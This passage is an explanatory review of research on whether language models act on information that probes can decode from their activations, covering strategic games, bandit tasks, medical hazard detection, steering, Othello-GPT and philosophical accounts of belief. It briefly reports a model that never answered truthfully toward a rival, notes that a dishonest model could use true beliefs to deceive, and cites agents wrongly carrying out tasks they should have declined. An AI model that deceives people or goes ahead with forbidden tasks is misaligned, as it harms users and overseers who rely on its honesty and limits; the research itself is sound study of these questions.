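When a game's payoffs are stated, researchers don't have to guess what an agent should value. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B) play a repeated game against an opponent who chose between actions A and B with fixed probabilities. The prompt listed all the moves so far and the points for every combination of actions, and the model had to answer with a single letter. A probe estimated the opponent's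 probabilities from the model's activations just before the model answered. The researchers then worked out the best response, the action that would earn the most points on average if the probe's estimate was right.

In about 95 per cent of 1,000 games, the best response would have earned more than Llama's own play. That percentage counts gains of any size, so the size of the loss is more informative. On a scale where choosing at random scores 0 and knowing the opponent's true probabilities scores 100, Llama scored about 34. The best response to the probe's estimate would have scored about 97.

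In many of these games, the model hardly needed a belief about its opponent to choose well. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so in about half the games one action should pay more whatever the opponent does. In their sample prompt, A earns the model 4.2 or 4.4 points, depending on the opponent's move, and B earns 9.6 or 7.9. A model that chooses A there has failed to compare the four payoffs in its prompt, and its estimate of the opponent's habits has nothing to do with the mistake.

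The models' preference for the letter A explains part of their poor play. When A was the best response, they often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was best, they gave B much lower and more varied probabilities. The preference stayed with A when Sobotka and colleagues listed B first, so it was not a preference for the first option. Writing the decoded estimate of the opponent's behaviour into the prompt made the models' choices more balanced and changed their play considerably, but did not reliably increase their scores.

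The letter A leads to different outcomes in different games, so a preference for it is less like a desire for an outcome than like the behaviour of Adams's heavily trained rats, which kept pressing the lever when they no longer wanted the food.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found other biases in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. They used a bandit problem, named after the slot machine. The model chooses among coloured buttons, each with its own hidden average reward, and has 50 presses to earn as much as it can. It has to try enough buttons to find a good one without wasting too many presses on bad ones. The models settled too early on the best button they had found. With ten buttons, the two larger models tried about 65 per cent of them on average and the smallest tried 40 per cent.

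The smallest model also tended to copy whatever its prompt contained most often. When the researchers gave it a made-up history in which one button appeared repeatedly, it chose that button 96 per cent of the time, even if the button gave low rewards. The largest model did so only 14 per cent of the time. Schmied and colleagues suggest that this tendency comes from learning to predict text, where a word that has already occurred several times is often a good guess for the next one.

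The models' written reasoning about the buttons was correct 87 per cent of the time. But even when it was correct, they chose the best button so far 64 per cent of the time. This could mean that they did not use their conclusions, or that a strong inclination towards immediate reward outweighed a conclusion about what would bring more reward in the long run. An observer who saw only the button presses could not tell which explanation was right.

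In either case, training can reduce the problem. Schmied and colleagues trained the models on their own reasoning, rewarding them for the points they earned. The models then explored more and acted on their reasoning more often, but still explored too little. In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer questions about scientific papers. Small models would sometimes correctly work out that the answer was in another part of the paper and then repeat the search they had just done. The researchers trained two small models to draft a plan before acting and then follow it. This made the models more efficient without making their answers less accurate, but it doesn't directly show that they acted on their conclusions more often.

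### Choosing without written reasoning

A model that has to answer with a single letter must compare its options without writing anything down. When it can write first, it can read its intermediate conclusions at each later step instead of working them out again. This may be why the gap in the grid world was smaller after reasoning. In Schmied and colleagues' tests, all three models tried only about a quarter of the ten buttons when they had to choose without reasoning.

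*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) reports a large difference of the same kind in a much bigger model. The researchers compared whether models recognised that a task needed an outside tool with whether they used the tool. Sometimes a model recognised the need but did not use the tool, and sometimes it used the tool without having recognised the need. For the version of Qwen3-235B that answers at once, the first result was more common than the second by 43 percentage points, as a share of all cases. For the version that reasons at length, the difference was only 2 points. The two versions also had different training, so reasoning may not account for all of the improvement.

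Okcu and colleagues tested the influence of written reasoning by changing it. They took the prompt from one decision, added part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move, and made the model choose immediately. On average, the model gave a probability between 0.60 and 0.67 to the move that the added reasoning had led to, and between 0.13 and 0.17 to its original move.

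They also added a sentence saying that the model's second-favourite move was the correct one. If the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7 at that point, it switched every time. If the probability was at least 0.95, it still switched 62.5 per cent of the time. A neutral sentence changed its choice in fewer than one case in ten.

These experiments leave little doubt that the text affects the choice, but they don't show that it does so by changing what the model believes about the grid, because the added sentence told the model which move to make. A more informative test would have added a false claim about the grid, such as a wall on the left, and checked whether the model took another route.

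Other data from the same study suggest that the model's changes of mind had little to do with whether it knew simple facts about the grid. The researchers stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. At some of these points they also asked it six questions about its surroundings, such as whether there was a wall to its right. Its preferred move changed 682 times between these points, but the correctness of any answer changed in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six answers were right before and after.

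Those 66 cases don't show that the model failed to act on what it knew. On the standard account, an agent needs a belief about which action will get it what it wants, and the six questions didn't cover that. A model could answer all six correctly and still plan its route badly, just as a traveller may know where she is and which roads are open but misjudge which route is shorter.

Some of the reasoning also came too late to affect the model's choice of move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the model explicitly concluded in favor of a move, it had nearly always settled on that move already, usually about 500 tokens earlier.

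### Does the decoded information reach the choice?

If a model acts as if it lacked useful information that a probe can read from its activations, perhaps nothing connects that information to the part of the model that selects the action. A medical study seems to provide a clear case. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, 400 patient messages and case descriptions and asked whether each contained a hazard that called for action. Physicians had classified 144 of them as hazardous. The model caught 65 of these, or 45.1 per cent.

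A probe trained on the model's activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 98.2 per cent. This means there is a 98.2 per cent chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen hazardous case higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Random scoring would give 50 per cent.

Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between the probe's AUROC of 98.2 per cent and the model's 45.1 per cent. But AUROC measures how well the probe ranks the cases, whereas the model's figure is the share of hazards it caught. It is fairer to compare how many cases each classified correctly. The probe got about 96 per cent right and the model got 70 per cent (281 of 400), since it also recognised 216 of the 256 benign cases.

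The researchers tried to make the model use the information by steering it. They calculated the average difference between its activations on hazards it caught and on hazards it missed, then added that difference while it was answering. At a high strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but undid 4 of the 65 correct detections. At a lower strength, it did no better than adding a random change. They also found 3,695 features of the activations that were associated with hazards and set the 20 most strongly associated to the levels typical of hazards the model had caught, but none of its answers changed. They suggest that later stages of the network compensated.

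Steering also had limited effects in the strategic games. Sobotka and colleagues shifted the model's activations in the direction their probe associated with a different kind of opponent. In the repeated games, this moved the model's choices closer to those it made against an actual opponent of that kind in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. For gpt-oss-20B in a simplified form of poker, it did so about half the time. In the grid world, Okcu and colleagues added a change associated with a particular move, and the model made that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, as often as after a random change. Replacing the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision produced that decision's move more often, but still only 20.8 per cent of the time.

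Weak steering is at most weak evidence that a model does not use the information. A speedometer shows a car's speed accurately, but pushing the needle does not make the car go faster. Similarly, a probe may read information in one place while the model uses it in another, or in a form that the probe only partly captures. The edits in the grid world are even weaker evidence about beliefs, because Okcu and colleagues made them where they could best read how decided the model was, rather than where they could best read its belief about its position.

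Sobotka and colleagues reply that their main evidence doesn't depend on steering, because the best response to the decoded estimate earns more points however the model works inside. They used only linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations. Each later part of the network begins with the same kind of operation, so it could pick up whatever such a probe finds. They also found that in Llama, one fact about the opponent became much easier to decode around layer 30, and the model's choice became easier to predict in layers 35 to 40. The information was therefore still available when the model was settling on an action, but this doesn't show that the model had turned it into an estimate it could act on.

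### What a probe may be reading

A probe learns from examples with known answers, so it may pick up a pattern that correlates with the right answer but that the model never uses. The medical probe may have done this, since its AUROC was already about 96 per cent at the earliest layer the researchers tested, where the model has done little more than encode the words. Much of the probe's success could therefore come from vocabulary.

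The cases also came from two sources. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real messages from patients. Labelling every physician-written case hazardous would correctly classify 92 per cent of the hazardous cases and 73 per cent of the benign ones, giving an AUROC of about 83 per cent without any medical knowledge. The probe did considerably better, so it must have detected something more. Testing it on the physician-written cases alone would show how much more.

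The model's side of the comparison has problems too. Basu and colleagues counted a hazard as caught only if the answer contained certain phrases, such as "call your doctor". But the model was prompted to advise a care coordinator, and it often wrote something like "contact the patient's healthcare provider" instead. With a better list of phrases, the share of hazards caught rose from 45.1 to 72.9 per cent. Even that may be slightly too low, because 21 of the hazards concerned privacy, and sensible answers to those might not mention doctors or emergencies.

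*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* gives another example of a gap that came mostly from misreading the model. Software searched the models' free text for the poker move they had decided on. The move it found differed from the one they made in 26.4 per cent of cases for Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and 22.0 per cent for Google's Flash-Lite. The software had often picked a move that the model mentioned and then rejected. When the models had to label their decision, the figures fell to 0.7 and 1.8 per cent.

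Sobotka and colleagues tested whether their probes were calculating facts that the models had not computed themselves. They trained a simple predictor on the payoffs and past moves alone, without any activations. For some hidden facts, such as which of two types of opponent the model was facing, this predictor did no better than chance and the probe did much better, so the model must have computed something useful. But the predictor was nearly as good as the probe at estimating the opponent's probabilities, which are close to a simple count of past moves. The probe may have recovered that count from a record of the moves without the model ever having formed an estimate. The calculation behind the 95 per cent figure relies on these probabilities.

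The models' statements about their opponents are therefore better evidence of a gap. When the researchers asked the models how likely the opponent was to make each move, their answers were less accurate than the probe's, but playing the best response to those answers would still have earned more than the models did. If a model can say that its opponent usually plays B but then chooses the worse reply to B, it has failed to use information it can at least work out when asked.

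Good play does not always depend on an accurate belief about the opponent. In one version of the game, the model had to identify the opponent's type from two possible tables of payoffs. The type was hardest to decode with probes in this version, yet Llama chose the best response 94 per cent of the time. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it may have chosen its action directly from the past moves and payoffs, without representing the type.

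If a model has formed a good estimate but doesn't use it when choosing, training should aim to connect the estimate to the choice. But the probe may have found only information from which an estimate could be formed, and then the model still needs to learn to form one. None of these experiments clearly separates these possibilities. The evidence that biases and the lack of written reasoning are causes is firmer, because researchers changed the labels or let the model reason and saw its behaviour change.

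*STOCKTAKE* (2026) takes another approach, comparing the agent with a program that sees the same evidence. The agent spends 26 simulated weeks deciding how much stock to order while six hidden conditions, including shifts in demand, affect its business. Both the agent and the program must infer these conditions from unreliable weekly signs. A program that knew the conditions would make the agent look bad even if the agent used its information perfectly. In terms of Okcu and colleagues' formula, using a program that doesn't know them stops the value of perfect information from counting against the agent.

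### Larger models and workarounds

Most of these experiments used models far less capable than today's best, and more capable models tend to act more consistently with their stated beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues also tested three commercial models, whose activations they could not read, so they asked the models to estimate the opponent's behaviour. GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without written reasoning, had almost no gap in the games with two actions. The best response to its stated estimate would have done better than the action it chose in only 8.5 per cent of these games. When the researchers added a third action, the figure rose to 28.1 per cent.

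GPT-5.4 mini also favoured one letter, in its case B. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing first, showed little of this bias. Sonnet's reasoning often included an estimate of what the opponent would do, and the researchers had added such an estimate to the smaller models' prompts to make their choices more balanced. Both findings fit the view that written reasoning helps a model use what it has worked out.

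Newer models still make a related mistake. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 leading models on 263 pairs of similar tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one that it should not. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, handling both tasks correctly in about 59 per cent of pairs. In pairs where the agent could do the task it should carry out, the median agent wrongly went ahead with the other task 41 per cent of the time. The test did not measure what the agents believed, so an agent that went ahead may have recognised the reason to stop and ignored it, or may never have noticed it.

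When a model has the right information but chooses badly, its developers can sometimes have code or a person make the choice instead. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model and a harness, the code that writes the model's prompts, processes its answers and calls outside tools. In Sobotka and colleagues' games, a few lines of such code could multiply the model's estimate of its opponent by the payoffs and pick the better action. Someone would have to state the payoffs in advance, which is easy for a game but much harder for a patient's message. For medical messages, Basu and colleagues propose using a probe as a separate alarm that would flag a case for human review when the model seems likely to have missed a hazard.

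## Is a representation that does not guide action a belief?

When a probe flags a dangerous message that the model missed, it must be reading something in the model's activations. Whether the model believed that the patient was in danger depends on what counts as a belief. If a belief is whatever guides an agent's actions, nobody can fail to act on one, and the gaps that researchers report between belief and action are impossible. If any stored information counts as a belief, such gaps are easy to find but mean little, since a filing cabinet also holds information that it does not act on.

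Defining a belief as a state that an agent relies on in reasoning and acting avoids both extremes but doesn't settle how much of each the state has to guide. Philosophers have mostly discussed this question by considering people whose behaviour conflicts with what they sincerely say.

### A professor with two sets of reactions

Schwitzgebel imagines Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for equality compelling and often argues for it. Yet on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. A good comment surprises her more when it comes from a black student, and her bias affects how she grades. When she helps to hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced that an applicant is intelligent if the applicant is black. She may know all this about herself and try to correct it. Does she believe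 that all races are equally intelligent?

Schwitzgebel thinks neither yes nor no is quite the right answer to whether Juliet believes in equality. She has only some of the dispositions that, on his view, make up the belief. He compares her to a computer that is stable except just after a print job. Its owner could call it stable if his son wants to play games on it, and unstable if a friend wants to print a dissertation, but a careful description would say when it crashes. Similarly, someone who wants to know which side Juliet will take in a debate can fairly be told that she believes in equality, but a black student deciding whether to take her class should be told that she doesn't.

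Gendler and the philosopher Aaron Zimmerman hold that people like Juliet simply believe what they sincerely judge to be true. Gendler attributes Juliet's other reactions to racist aliefs rather than beliefs, because beliefs respond to evidence and these reactions persist despite it. Schwitzgebel replies that habits respond to evidence too. For example, someone who starts parking in a new place may soon walk the right way without thinking. Juliet's stated opinion, however, may depend so much on her politics that contrary evidence would change it only slowly. Frankish, in *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias*, discusses a similar case and also doubts that all such biases are mere associations. Juliet's bias leads her to conclusions about particular essays and applicants, so it looks more like a premise in her reasoning than like the fear visitors feel on a glass walkway.

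David Hunter takes the opposite view, that Juliet believes black people are less intelligent but is alienated from this belief, much as a smoker can be from his desire for a cigarette. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, likewise argues that when speech and action conflict, only one of them can be essential to belief, and he denies that it is speech. Juliet's students and job applicants have good reason to care most about how she treats them. But Hunter's answer leaves out what she concludes when she thinks the question through, which also affects her behaviour, for instance when she tries to interpret a black student's comment generously.

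Juliet's degree of belief in racial equality may instead change with her situation, high in a debate and low in the classroom. Rowbottom's *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* defends this view of people who act against what they profess. Schwitzgebel objects that it leaves unclear what she believes while mowing the lawn and thinking about something else. She can also react both ways at once, as when she agrees with a black student's essay on racial equality but gives it too low a grade.

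In *Against dispositionalism* (2017), Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that Juliet has both an egalitarian belief and a racist one, stored in separate fragments of memory. She uses the egalitarian belief when she speaks and plans consciously, while the racist one affects low-level behaviour such as crossing the street to avoid someone. The philosopher David Lewis gave an everyday example of such fragments from his own beliefs. He once thought that Nassau Street ran north to south, that the nearby railway ran east to west, and that the two were parallel.

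On this account, a person can store a belief and still fail to use it. Ben believes the bridge is closed but keeps driving towards it because he does not access that belief in time. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish such failures of access from failures of storage. For example, a man who can't recall an old acquaintance's name but recognises it when he hears it must still have it in memory.

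Schwitzgebel asks whether saying that Juliet believes both things adds anything but confusion. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that it explains her behaviour, whereas a list of dispositions only describes it. But her behaviour doesn't divide as neatly as they suggest. Grading an essay is conscious and deliberate, yet her bias affects it. They could say that both fragments influence the grade, but unless they specify in advance which fragment affects which behaviour, their account will fit almost anything she does.

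These views have different implications for whether Juliet fails to act on a belief.

| View | What Juliet believes | Does she fail to act on a belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Gendler, Zimmerman | The races are equally intelligent | Yes, often |
| Hunter | They are not | No, but she speaks against her belief |
| Rowbottom | It depends on the situation | No, since her belief changes too |
| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum | Both | Yes, but she then acts on the other belief |
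| Schwitzgebel | In between | There is no simple answer |

Schwitzgebel's description seems the safest, since it covers everything Juliet does without relying on assumptions about how her memory works. But he recommends it as a definition and does not claim to have discovered what belief really is. One reason he gives in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* is that a definition requiring a lot of matching behaviour encourages people to examine themselves. If believing were only a matter of sincere judgement, Juliet could be satisfied with her beliefs about race and overlook how she treats her students.

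He also says that Ben knows all along that the bridge is closed, even though he only partly believes it. In his view, knowledge is a capacity, and belief is a tendency to act and react in certain ways. The same could be true of the small model that walked into walls in a grid world but gave correct answers when asked whether they were there.

### Four conditions for a language model

Nobody can open Juliet's memory to look for two fragments, but researchers can record and change every number that a language model computes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking for beliefs inside the model. They set four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

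- **Accuracy:** what researchers decode from the representation is mostly true on subjects where the model should know the truth.
- **Coherence:** the decoded beliefs are roughly consistent, stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence, and extend to combinations of sentences.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding works across different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on the representation, in the way an agent relies on a belief, to work out what to say.

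Accuracy is a condition because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. The condition still allows for false beliefs. Once a method works on settled facts, researchers can use it to find where the model is wrong.

None of the first three conditions is enough to identify a belief, even if a representation meets it well. Accuracy is not enough because many other properties coincide with truth on the simple facts that researchers use for testing, such as being easy to verify online or believed by most Westerners. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that had identified true sentences with over 80 per cent accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. Coherence is easier to test, because researchers don't need to know whether the number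 of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd to check that a model doesn't believe both. But what most Westerners believe may be about as coherent as the truth. As for uniformity, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that models sometimes represent truth differently even in closely related sentences, such as positive and negative statements about cities.

Use is the condition most closely tied to action, and Herrmann and Levinstein think it is harder to test for beliefs than for simpler representations. If researchers change a model's representation of the word "people" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" as the next word instead of "are". But they can't say how changing a belief should affect the output unless they know what the model is trying to do, because having more true beliefs would help an honest model inform people and a dishonest one deceive them.

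Herrmann and Levinstein suggest avoiding this problem by stating the goal. Suppose a user tells a model that they are going out in the rain, want to stay dry and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A model that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true should recommend the umbrella. If researchers change this representation to false and the model recommends the newspaper instead, that is evidence that it uses the representation as a belief. The test works because the user supplies a desire for the belief to combine with.

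Outside such tests, the agent's goal is often unclear. As *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, we can be fairly sure that a dog wants food, so we can infer from its behaviour what it believes about an unattended plate. With a language model, we may be unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. If the model only converses, its speech and actions are also hard to tell apart, so when it contradicts itself, it is hard to know which statement to believe. Telling speech from action is less of a problem with agents that move around a grid or run commands on a computer.

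### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe's success does not establish that the model uses the information the probe extracts, partly because the probe may have computed the answer itself. Activations contain much information about the input, and a powerful enough probe can learn to calculate nearly anything from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how to check for this. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these labels. ELMo could not have learned the random labels, so a probe could predict them only by memorising which word had which label.

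A small neural network used as a probe identified parts of speech with 97.3 per cent accuracy, but it also got 92.8 per cent of the labels right in a control task where they were random. A simpler linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and only 71.2 per cent on the control task. The linear probe's success is therefore better evidence about ELMo. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the comparison isn't perfect, because the control task rewards pure memorising in a way that the real task does not. "Love" always has the same label in the control task, but in real English it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb.

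Even a probe that only reads what the model has computed may pick up by-products that do not guide the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) examined a probe that identifies true statements from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They split the activations into many features and found that those most closely aligned with the probe overlapped by only about 12 per cent with those that most affected the model's answers. Removing features in both sets changed up to 27 per cent of the answers. Removing the same number of features found only in the probe's set changed the probe's readings but just 6 per cent of the answers, compared with 1 per cent for random features. Much of what the probe relied on therefore had little effect on the model's answers.

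### Changing the board inside Othello-GPT

Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing that representation and seeing what the model does. The best-known example involves the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the player then flips the trapped discs.

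Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small model, Othello-GPT, to predict legal Othello moves from lists of earlier moves. Its training data contained no boards, but probes could recover the position of every disc from its activations. To test whether the model used this information, they changed the activations until the probes decoded a board that differed from the real one in a single square and so had different legal moves. The model's predictions then matched the altered board rather than the real one, so the representation had helped determine them.

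*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) later found that seven language models trained on the game all learned the layout of the board. Othello-GPT is a clear test of whether a model uses its representation because it has only one task, so researchers know exactly how a change to the board should affect its output. Having only one task is also a reason to hesitate before calling the representation a belief, since it guides only predictions of legal moves, whereas Juliet's opinion about equality, despite its limits, affects her arguments, her emotions and her attempts to be fair.

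A successful edit can be harder to interpret in a more general model. Marks and Tegmark asked models whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, and changed the activations that seemed to represent truth. If the answer changes from "true" to "false", the model may no longer believe that Paris is in France, or the edit may only have made the word "false" more likely. One could test which happened by asking the edited model to plan a train journey to Paris. If its belief has changed, its route should change too.

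### Why a failed edit proves little

If researchers change a representation and the model behaves as before, their edit may have used the wrong categories. Li and colleagues needed complex probes to recover the state of the board from Othello-GPT. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that much simpler probes were enough, and that they could control the model's predictions with simple arithmetic on its activations. But as van Duijn and colleagues explain, this worked only if the researchers classified discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and not as black or white. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. Anyone who had tried only simple edits from black to white might have wrongly concluded that the model did not use its representation of the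 board.

A model may also hold the same information in several places. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that changing a model's activations in a certain way reliably switches the language it writes in, so the model clearly uses what that change affects. But removing the corresponding part of the activations does not fully erase the language information, because the model seems to represent it more widely. The best layer for this change also varies between models.

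Editing a representation may fail to change behaviour because the edit is too weak, or the test may be unable to detect an effect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a model that never answered truthfully when dealing with a rival. The researchers shifted its activations along a direction associated with the truth, by up to about 9 per cent of their typical size, and found no consistent effect on its answers. The rate of truthful answers was already zero, so it could not fall even if an edit made the model less truthful.

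Okcu and colleagues therefore limit their negative result in the grid world to the edits they tried, and they call for stronger ones. A failed edit is stronger evidence if the same method has changed the model's behaviour in a comparable case. *Representation Without Control* (2026) recommends combining probes with steering. This is a stronger test than either alone, but only a successful edit gives a fairly clear answer.

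### Can decoded information count as a belief anyway?

Sobotka and colleagues call the information that their probes decode "internal beliefs", whether or not the model uses it. They follow game theorists, who define a belief as a probability distribution over hidden facts that a player needs to choose well, such as an opponent's habits. The researchers know these facts in their games, so they define a belief mainly by its accuracy and do not rely on the other three conditions. They deliberately leave use out of the definition because they want to measure how far the model uses the information, and requiring use would exclude any information the model has but doesn't use.

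With this definition, they can also answer the objection that the probe may capture only part of a richer representation that actually governs the model's choices. If that representation does not use the accurate estimate the probe found, they count this as a belief-action gap too, and the objection only suggests how the gap arises.

This is a reasonable way to use the word in a game, as long as readers don't take it in the ordinary sense. But the gap is then between the information available to a model and its actions, which is less surprising than a gap between what the model relies on and what it does. A student may have the right formula in her notes and use the wrong one in an exam. It would be odd to say she failed to act on her beliefs, even though her notes made a better answer possible.

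More seriously, a probe trained to find the truth may overlook a false belief. Suppose Llama miscounts its opponent's moves, concludes that he usually plays A, and chooses the best reply to A. The correct record of his moves may still be in its activations, and the probe could learn to estimate his real habits from that record. The researchers would then report a belief-action gap, in which the model failed to act on an accurate belief. But the model would have acted sensibly on a false belief, so this would be an error case, like Othello's murder of Desdemona.

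Sobotka and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also asking the models for their estimates, which likewise implied better moves than the models made. But they warn that what a model reports may have little to do with the computation behind its choices. Slocum and colleagues took another approach, training a probe on one set of facts and applying it to the false claims they had taught to Llama. They had not trained the probe to give the right answers about those claims, so it could detect that the model was mistaken about them.
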